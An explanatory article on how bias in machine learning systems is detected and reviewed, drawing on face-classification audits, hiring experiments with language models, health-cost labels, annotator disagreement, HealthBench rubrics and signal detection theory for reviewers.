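# Diverse and Qualified Review in Detecting Bias in Machine Learning Systems

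## What bias in machine learning is and who reviews for it

Machine learning systems are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Employers use them to screen job applicants, police forces use them to search photographs, and more than a billion people use the ones that write text. A system is biased when it systematically treats or depicts some groups worse than others without a good reason. A reviewer is anyone who examines a system's data, design or outputs for bias, whether or not they helped to build it. Developers usually review their own systems, but critics have long argued that they overlook problems that people with other backgrounds or training would notice.

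### Gender Shades

Much of that argument goes back to one audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial programs that classified the person in a photograph as male or female. The work began by accident when Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, led a team building an art installation. Users moved coloured patterns by moving their heads, which a commercial face-analysis program tracked. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the ethnically diverse team had to rely on a lighter-skinned member for public showings because the tracking did not work reliably on darker skin. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face, and the others consistently got her gender wrong. In the New York Times'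 *When the robot doesn't see dark skin* (2018), she recalled putting on a white mask so that software would detect her.

One person's trouble with a program could be due to lighting or bad luck. To find out, Buolamwini and Gebru needed many faces of known sex and skin type, which the existing test collections did not offer. In IJB-A, a US government collection that explicitly aimed for geographic diversity, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. The two researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They and a third annotator recorded each person's apparent sex and skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. A surgical dermatologist then made the final decision on skin types. Types I to III counted as lighter and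 types IV to VI as darker.

Share of faces that each program misclassified, in per cent:

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. For women with the darkest skin type, two of the programs were wrong about 46% of the time, almost as often as random guessing would be. Poor photographs could have explained this, since the portraits from some African parliaments varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore checked the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality and covered a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors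 in that subset were on darker-skinned women.

The companies have not made public what they tested before release. Their documentation included no results on any standard gender-classification test, and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed all warranties of accuracy. Either the companies had not broken their results down by sex and skin type together, or they had done so and sold the products anyway. Omitting that breakdown would have been ordinary practice at the time. For example, the developers of one face recognition system had reported 97.35% accuracy on a well-known collection of celebrity photographs without a breakdown by race or gender. Other researchers estimated that the collection was 77.5% male and 83.5% White.

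In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test and found that all three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, whose products the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that publicity contributed to the improvements, though it was probably not the only cause. An IBM executive told MIT News that his company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and had not built it specifically in response to the first audit.

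Demographic disparities have been harder to remove from face recognition, the related task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that the accuracy of most algorithms it examined differed between demographic groups (infoDOCKET, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, 2019). Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that such disparities persist in NIST's latest results. Some of the disparity comes from the photographs rather than the algorithms. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the causes of missed matches include under-exposed photographs of dark-skinned people and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people.

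### How a system learns and how developers score it

To build a gender classifier, developers collect photographs and give each one a label, "male" or "female". The people who supply labels are called annotators. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The developers then test the program on examples it has not seen, often from a public collection called a benchmark, and count how often its outputs match those labels. The labels they treat as correct are called the ground truth, whoever produced them. Sometimes a label is only a proxy, as when a patient's health costs are used to represent how ill the patient is.

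A single score of this kind depends heavily on who is in the test set. If IBM's four error rates in the table had applied to a test set with the same mix of people as IJB-A, where 59.4% were lighter-skinned men, the average error would have been about 5% instead of 12%. The error rate for darker-skinned women would have been the same.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then tune them to produce desired outputs, a stage called post-training. In hiring, a traditional screening program learns from ratings that people gave earlier applicants, so it tends to reproduce those people's habits. A language model can rate applicants without having seen any such ratings, which makes it harder to trace why it rates some applicants above others.

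### What counts as bias

*Gender Shades* measured unequal error rates, a form of bias in which programs are wrong more often about some people than about others. A second form is unequal allocation, in which a system gives fewer interviews, loans or other goods to members of one group than to comparable members of another. Job applicants allege this second form against Workday, whose screening software is widely used by large employers. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face their class-action claims, which it denies.

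Bias also includes content that stereotypes or demeans people. Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi (2026), writing for the Australian science agency CSIRO, describe a simulated recruitment exercise in which they had two AI models produce 300 profiles of software engineers, recommend candidates and draw the ones the models preferred. The results showed both unequal allocation, with recommendations that leaned towards men, especially for senior roles, and stereotyped content, with pictures that leaned towards people who were young, slim and light-skinned.

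Whether a difference is unjustified is partly a judgement. If one group of applicants has more experience, a higher average score for that group is not necessarily bias.

### Bias in one output and bias across many

Reviewers can recognise output-level bias from a single output, such as a racial slur or a story in which the only Black character is a servant. They can detect pattern-level bias only by comparing many outputs. If a program mistakes a darker-skinned woman for a man, for example, a reviewer cannot tell from that one error that the program gets gender wrong forty times as often for women like her as for lighter-skinned men.

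Stereotyping can be visible in a single output or only across many. *Language models generate widespread intersectional biases*, an analysis of 500,000 outputs from five older models, reports that the models were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to omit or subordinate characters from racial, gender or sexual minorities. A careful reader may notice subordination in one story, but omission is harder to detect that way because any single story may reasonably have no gay characters.

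British police have met the same problem. They run about 25,000 searches a month in which an algorithm compares an image of an unknown person with some 19 million custody photographs. A trained operator examines the candidates it returns, and an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms. These safeguards had always been in place, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory. However, it took the laboratory's test to measure the algorithm's bias. At one lower setting, searches wrongly returned a candidate 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Operators can correctly reject false matches but have no way of seeing these rates.

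Finding a bias also does not guarantee that it will be corrected. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that police forces had successfully opposed a corrective measure because it produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm.

### The correspondence experiments

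In hiring, researchers look for pattern-level bias with correspondence experiments. They send out applications that differ only in details such as the applicant's name and compare the responses. Social scientists have used this method on human employers for decades. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues applied it to language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The team, which included Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School, obtained applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview.

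They began with a simpler check, required by New York City's law on automated hiring, which compares the rates at which groups pass a screen. GPT-3.5 scored applicants from 1 to 5, and the result depended on the pass mark. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. At a pass mark of 4, White applicants passed more often, and at 3 the rates hardly differed. The estimates were imprecise, and even a clear gap could have reflected real differences between the applicants.

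In the experiment, the team made eight versions of each real application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities, chosen at random. They kept the work history and the substance of the interview answers the same, so any average difference in scores had to come from the identity cues.

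The models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above White ones. The 2024 study covered eight models. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern, and by then the team had extended the test to eleven models. The differences were modest, a few percentage points in the share of candidates hired. For GPT-3.5, they persisted when the team reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, the researchers suspect that post-training meant to remove bias overcorrected, and they warn against treating the result as a "fairness fix".

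Nobody could have found this by reading the models' assessments one at a time. Gaebler and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of a tenth of a point, but the supplement to their article puts the random variation in one applicant's score at around half a point. A larger audit had the same difficulty. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, made the same decision on both profiles in 94% of pairs. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs amounts to a bias of 2.12 percentage points in favor of White-named candidates, but someone who saw only one of the 443 pairs would have concluded that the model favored Black-named candidates.

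The direction of the bias also varies. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, every model released in 2024 or later showed either no significant racial gap or one in favour of Black-coded names, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or sex. The GPT-3.5-turbo they tested favoured White and male names, whereas the GPT-3.5 that Gaebler and colleagues tested favoured women and minorities. The two studies used different model versions, instructions and applications, any of which could account for the reversal. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models for advice about named people, for example when negotiating over a car, and found that names associated with minorities and women fared worse, with Black women's names faring worst. In a résumé-scoring study described in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), models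 favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. A reviewer who looks only for the familiar direction of discrimination can therefore miss a bias or report one that is not there.

The method can also miss some bias. A model that ignored names would pass, even if it marked people down for a phrase or former job common in one group. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious cues from the applications, and a statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

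### Qualified reviewers and diverse groups

People who call for better reviewers may have different qualifications in mind. Technical skill is the ability to examine data and code, build a test and calculate error rates for each group. Domain knowledge is a professional's knowledge of the field where people use the system, such as a physician's or a recruiter's. Lived experience is what a person knows from belonging to a group, or from being treated as a member of it.

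*Gender Shades* drew on all of these. Buolamwini's experience with her own face in a faulty art installation made her suspect bias, and without it perhaps nobody would have measured the error rates. A dermatologist's training made the skin-type labels defensible. The technical work turned her anecdote into error rates that the companies could not easily dismiss.

Diversity describes a group whose members differ in background, whereas a qualification belongs to a person. Six engineers from six countries make a diverse panel but may have no domain knowledge, while a dermatologist working alone is qualified to review skin-type labels but does not make the review diverse. Evidence that diverse teams do better therefore doesn't show that any particular member is good at spotting bias, and evidence that one member is good at it doesn't show that diverse teams do better.

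Bano and Zowghi call for participation by affected groups and for engineers who know some social science. Such proposals rest on the empirical claim that diverse and qualified reviewers catch bias that developers miss. *Gender Shades* fits this claim but cannot establish it, because it is famous for having succeeded and nobody had other reviewers examine the same programs for comparison. A fair test would have different kinds of reviewers judge the same material, and would count both the bias they catch and their false alarms. It would also need someone to supply an agreed answer about which cases are biased.

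## Who decides what counts as a correct output

A system's ground truth results from a series of human decisions. Somebody chooses what the system should predict, defines the categories, writes instructions for the annotators, recruits them, combines their answers and settles any remaining disputes. For a language model, somebody also writes the criteria for a good answer or collects people's preferences between answers. Bias that enters at any of these points is hard to find later, because developers normally test the finished system against labels produced by the same decisions.

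### Choosing what to predict

Developers and their clients usually choose the prediction target before they hire any annotators. One such choice distorted how American health systems picked patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to score patients by how much care they are likely to need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

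Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to receive the same score. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

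The algorithm did not use race. Its bias came from its label, the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Sick people cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

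An auditor who checked the algorithm's calibration, a common test that compares predictions with the chosen label, would have found almost no difference between Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But if Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, then Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost. The researchers could see this only because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which the label left out.

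They then trained three new predictors in the same way, using a different label for each, and looked at the patients that each placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used for training | Black patients in the top group (%) | Share of all costs in the top group (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
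| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

A developer could defend any of the three labels, and each predictor also did reasonably well on the outcomes it was not built to predict. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first predictor to the last.

The manufacturer had followed the rest of its industry in choosing costs as the outcome to predict. The Society of Actuaries also scored ten leading algorithms on how well they predicted costs when it compared them. The choice made some sense, since the programmes exist partly to save money. Doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment and could have corrected the result, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted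 health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Collecting more data does not solve this kind of problem and can make it worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) give the example of courts that use the risk of another arrest as a proxy for the risk of another crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch more of them, but is more likely to be arrested again for the same reason. Adding the neighbourhood to a model will therefore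 improve its predictions of arrests but may worsen its predictions of crime. More generally, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when an input enters a model linearly, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome if, given the other inputs, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. Because nobody can observe every crime, developers have to rely on assumptions about the correlation with the true outcome.

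Where better labels exist, comparing them need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing between candidate labels and applies it to the health-cost case using data on only 1,024 patients. But a developer has to suspect a problem with the label before running such a comparison.

### Defining the categories and writing the guidelines

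Researchers, product teams or domain experts then decide which answers are possible. The programs in *Gender Shades* could answer only "male" or "female", so no test of their accuracy could register a person who is neither. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation from seven major conferences, found that developers often reduce identity to two genders or a few broad racial groups because simple categories are easier to compute with.

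Experts can also define categories that do not work in practice. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, studied a scheme for sorting sentences in commercial documents by how they might persuade a buyer. Domain experts had defined three persuasive categories, covering performance, user experience and safety, and a fourth for sentences that made no such appeal, and they wanted each sentence to have exactly one category. They also broke each persuasive category into three yes-or-no questions. Annotators' answers showed that nearly half of the sentences that fitted any persuasive category fitted more than one. An annotator who has to pick one must decide, for example, whether savings matter more than safety, and the finished dataset does not record that decision.

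Written guidelines are supposed to limit such choices. Rair and colleagues distinguish prescriptive guidelines, used to get annotators to apply one interpretation, from descriptive ones, used to record how people's judgements vary. Problems arise when a team collects personal opinions and then treats them as if everyone had applied the same rule.

Even a careful definition leaves room for judgement. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had annotators label 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They told annotators to count a comment as sexist if it belittled women, treated them unfairly, reinforced a stereotype about them or excused harm against them, and wrote separate guidelines for each dialect, with local examples. The definition does not settle whether religious advice about modest dress reinforces a stereotype. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose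 language model, flagged such advice more often than the annotators did, even when given the same definition. Bazaid and Zubiaga count this as over-flagging, which is correct if the annotators set the standard, but the model's answers would have counted as correct if the annotators had objected to the same advice.

### Recruiting annotators

The research team, or a company it pays, decides who will label the data. Bazaid and Zubiaga at first required only that annotators live in the right country. In the pilot, some participants' labels differed markedly from the others'. One of these participants had a different nationality, and another had been born and was living outside the region. The researchers then required annotators to be nationals of the country whose dialect they would label, to have been born there and to live there. This makes sense for a dataset meant to show how each community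 judges sexism, but it also excludes migrants, who may see the same comments differently.

Each dialect had three annotators, two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, so the men could outvote the woman on whether a comment demeaned women. Older people had no say. The makeup of these groups may or may not have changed the labels. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, reports that the effect of group identity depends on the task and that identity does not reliably predict how an individual will answer.

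Platforms tend to judge annotators by their speed, past accuracy and agreement with others. Munir and colleagues argue that this pushes workers, who are often poorly protected, to guess what the client wants instead of giving their honest view. An annotator who disagrees because of relevant experience can look just like a careless one. Their review is a qualitative reading of the literature, so it cannot show how often good annotators lose work in this way.

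Developers also choose which examples the annotators see. Sexist comments are rare, so Bazaid and Zubiaga used a language model to find likely ones. It flagged 16.8% of the 77,603 comments they had collected. They sampled these more heavily, so that flagged comments made up 41.9% of those sent for annotation. They kept many unflagged comments because a dataset built only from flagged ones would lack the kinds of sexism the model missed.

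### Combining the answers and settling disputes

Most teams reduce several annotators' answers to one label by majority vote. If two of three annotators call a comment sexist, it gets the same label as a comment that all three call sexist, and a system that gives the third annotator's answer is marked wrong. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that models made more errors on comments that annotators disagreed about. Some of those errors match an answer that one of the annotators gave.

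Researchers used the same dataset to test two alternatives to the majority label. The first, soft labels, trains a model on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, so a comment that two of three annotators call sexist is labelled two-thirds sexist. The second trains the model to predict each annotator's label separately. Neither changed overall accuracy against the majority label much. Soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators on contested comments but took them further away on unanimous ones, and neither approach reliably identified which comments people would dispute.

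When a vote does not settle the matter, a senior annotator, an expert or the project's authors usually decide. In *Gender Shades*, a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. An adjudicator with relevant expertise can correct a mistaken majority, but can also impose a personal view on a question that has no single answer. Someone who receives only the final labels cannot tell which happened. Xu and Jurgens note that few datasets include individual answers and information about the annotators, and that this has held back research on disagreement.

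### Telling mistakes from differences of view

Survey researchers and psychologists have long had to separate what people think from errors in recording it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply their methods to annotation. In its simplest form, their model treats the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as a sum:

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

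Here *μ*ⱼ is the correct answer, *βⱼ* is the difficulty of the item, *ρ*ᵢ is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as a lack of medical knowledge, and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ covers passing influences such as tiredness. Labels are usually categories, not quantities, so in practice the sum determines the probability that the annotator gives the correct label.

Chew and colleagues allow for real differences of view by replacing the single correct answer *μ*ⱼ with *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ, where *δ*ᵢⱼ is how far annotator *i*'s considered reading of item *j* departs from the shared one. For example, one person may consistently find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another consistently does not, and neither has made a mistake. But an annotator who labels a true statement about vitamin D and bone fractures as false has made an error, even if they do so consistently.

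A single round of labels cannot separate these terms, so the researchers used a dataset with two rounds. Four annotators had read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later they judged everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

The results depended on what counted as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale), and the odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous items as for the rest. When they counted only answers that annotators later rejected themselves, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 between items), and the odds of an error for ambiguous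 items were 0.68 times those for the rest. People often disagreed with the consensus about an ambiguous sentence and still stood by their answer two months later.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single truth, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The dataset had only four annotators, and the measure of ambiguity came from their own answers, so a strong link with disagreement is less surprising. In a further analysis of whether annotators accepted each other's labels, items varied almost as much as the judges' strictness (0.97 and 1.08), which looks more like a mixture of single and individual truths. The researchers also acknowledge that two people may agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut.

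The model also cannot detect a bias that every annotator shares. Because nobody in the data departs from it, the bias becomes part of the apparent correct answer, and adding more annotators of the same kind will not reveal it.

### Perspectivism and the case for one standard

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement among annotators can be informative and that developers should keep it instead of averaging it away. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) describes two forms, drawn from earlier work by Cabitza and colleagues. Weak perspectivism accepts that annotators differ and may weight some more than others, but still produces one label. Strong perspectivism keeps the whole spread of answers, or predicts a separate answer for each group, on the grounds that several answers can be valid at once.

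The main argument for the strong form is that a majority label on a question of values reflects the views of whichever group supplied the most annotators. Munir and colleagues go further and call the single standard a governance choice, made for efficiency, that erases the experience of people outside the majority.

Critics can object that some answers are wrong. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A dataset that preserves every answer includes these slips, and a model trained on it may learn careless mistakes as if they were points of view. Sirotkina accepts this objection for factual questions, such as whether a bill has passed, and reserves strong perspectivism for evaluative ones. The boundary is not always clear, since annotators also disagree about medical diagnoses and even parts of speech.

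A single standard is also necessary wherever somebody has to act. A moderator must remove a comment or leave it up, and a hospital must give a patient a place or refuse one. If a model predicts that two-thirds of readers would find a comment sexist, the moderator still needs someone to decide what proportion is enough to remove it. Laws and company policies also need to treat similar cases the same way, which is difficult if the answer changes with the annotator. Strong perspectivism still leaves somebody with the power to set the standard, because somebody has to decide which groups count and whom to recruit from them.

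These arguments justify making a single decision at the end of the process, but not discarding the individual answers before then. Developers who keep those answers can still calculate a majority or apply a different rule later, but if they keep only the majority label, they cannot recover the minority views.

### HealthBench and the physicians' standard

Language models write long answers that rarely match a single correct text, so developers need other ways to judge them. One is preference data, in which annotators choose the better of two answers. Post-training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they chose. Annotators don't have to give reasons, so the data can reflect their liking for a familiar dialect or for opinions they agree with, as well as their concern for accuracy. The other is a rubric, a list of written criteria with points attached, which at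 least makes the standard visible.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is a prominent example. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics, while a language model generated most of the conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each criterion adds points for something desirable or deducts them for an error or a safety risk. Another language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. OpenAI decided to ask physicians and chose the grader, and the physicians decided what a good answer should contain and how much each part matters.

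Companies and researchers now rely on these judgements well beyond the original test. At the launch, OpenAI said models already outperformed experts at writing responses to the benchmark's examples, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reuses the criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries Google shows above its search results.

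Physicians do not always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case, and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals. Differences in how strict the physicians generally were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. The wording and subject of the criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. That remainder could reflect real differences of opinion or random noise, and the data cannot separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice.

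Some of the disagreement seems avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. This suggests that clearer test cases would help, although missing context and ambiguity accounted for only about 3% of the variation. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, so replacing it with a better grader would not remove the uncertainty about what counts as correct.

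Physicians can also agree on a criterion that is wrong for a patient in another country. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan. The originals contained foreign emergency numbers, American blood-pressure categories and insurance arrangements that do not exist there. In a case about cough syrup, replacing only the drug's name would have penalised a model for correctly describing the ingredients of the Japanese product. The team graded 18 models with both a plain translation and the adapted version. Among the criteria they had changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped between the two versions, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the same grading. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.82 (where 1 means an identical order), so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed most of the problem.

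GPT-5.5 drafted the adapted version, and Japanese specialists accepted its proposal for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Munir and colleagues warn that people who check a machine's suggestions tend to confirm the plausible ones. As a safeguard, Hisada and colleagues had two other physicians review each case without knowing who had written what. These reviewers objected to 5.0% of the accepted drafts, compared with 14.1% of the plain translations that the specialists had kept. The drafts were therefore probably quite good, though the reviewers were also reacting to a finished text and might have written different criteria themselves. When the two physicians graded the same model answers, they agreed on 75.6% of the judgements. Hisada and colleagues, mainly the physicians among them, settled the rest.

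*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, also criticises all of the physicians' criteria in HealthBench for having no stated rationale for their weights and no formal link to medical evidence. It instead generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, which moves the decision about what counts as correct to the committees that write those guidelines.

The other objection is that the rubrics came from physicians and not from patients, whose priorities may differ. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), clinicians and patients both rated a diagnostic chatbot favourably, but clinicians were more positive on the criteria both groups used. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT answers physicians rated as more complete and accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, though the study had only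 ten laypeople and five physicians, so this finding is tentative. A benchmark could ask patients whether they understood the advice and still rely on physicians to judge safety, since patients are poor judges of whether a dose is safe.

### Political neutrality

Political neutrality has no outside check comparable to patient outcomes in medicine, so AI companies that test their chatbots for political slant have to define neutrality themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such tests in late 2025. OpenAI looked for specific faults, such as a chatbot presenting political opinions as its own or covering only one side of a dispute. Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposing sides and checked whether they answered both with the same care. Both companies wrote their own definitions and used language models to grade the answers, rather than having a panel of voters from different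 parties set or apply the standard.

Reasonable people could accept or reject either definition. Equal treatment of two sides seems fair when they disagree about values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality. But if they disagree about a fact and the evidence favours one side, giving both equally supportive answers will mislead somebody. A company could instead have its chatbot follow the evidence, but partisans often dispute which questions the evidence has settled. It could also aim for the middle of public opinion, but that differs between countries and changes over time.

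Asking people from across the political spectrum would bring in those who are missing, but it would not produce one neutral answer. Sirotkina collected about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images from 5,575 American adults and trained a classifier to predict which groups would rate an image more favourably. She then applied it to protest photographs that other researchers had already scored for how violent they looked. The classifier predicted that Republicans and conservatives would view the images with higher violence scores more favourably. These are predictions, not new ratings of the photographs, but they suggest that a single violence score that looks like a factual description can correlate with political differences its users don't see.

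## How reviewers and panels detect bias, in numbers

Once somebody has decided which outputs count as biased, a reviewer can still miss a biased output or flag a clean one. Counting only the biases caught would give a perfect score to someone who flags everything. Psychologists use signal detection theory, developed for tasks such as spotting an enemy signal on a noisy radar screen, to separate skill at telling biased outputs from clean ones from readiness to flag. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it for people who check AI outputs for unfairness.

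### Sensitivity and threshold

The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of bias. Biased outputs give more on average, but some clean outputs look more biased than some biased ones. The reviewer flags an output when the evidence exceeds a personal threshold. In the standard version, the evidence follows one bell curve for clean outputs and another of the same width for biased outputs.

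Let *H* be the share of biased outputs that a reviewer flags and *F* the share of clean outputs that the same reviewer flags. Sensitivity, written *d*′, and the threshold, *c*, are then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, or *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a *d*′ of 0 flags clean and biased outputs equally often. The threshold is measured from the midpoint between the curves, and a positive value means the reviewer wants stronger evidence before flagging.

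Suppose two invented reviewers, Ana and Ben, each examine the same 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are biased.

| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* | Biased outputs flagged | Clean outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 40 | 285 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.13 | 1.38 | 0.44 | 30 | about 124 |

Ana catches more bias than Ben, but she is no better at telling biased outputs from clean ones. If Ben lowered his threshold to hers, he would get almost exactly her results. The share of correct answers doesn't show who is better either, because someone who never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time, compared with about 86% for Ben and 70.5% for Ana.

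Which threshold is better depends on how common bias is and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the standard rule. Applied to bias, it tells the reviewer to flag an output when the evidence is at least *β*\* times as likely to come from a biased output as from a clean one, where

*β*\* = [P(clean) / P(biased)] × [(*V*₍clear₎ + *C*₍false flag₎) / (*V*₍catch₎ + *C*₍miss₎)]

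Here *V* is the value of each kind of correct answer and *C* is the cost of each kind of mistake. In the example, Ana catches ten more biased outputs than Ben and wrongly flags about 160 more clean ones, so her threshold is better than his only if a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false flag. If half of the 1,000 outputs were biased, she would catch 100 more biased outputs than Ben and wrongly flag 85 more clean ones, and her threshold would be better even if the two mistakes were equally bad.

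### Why skill cannot make up for missing information

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on this approach in a framework for human oversight. In their framework, monitoring can succeed only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Training can help with noticing and interpreting but cannot supply information that a single case does not contain. They therefore assign monitoring fairness between groups to a longer-term layer of oversight, which uses data aggregated over days or weeks.

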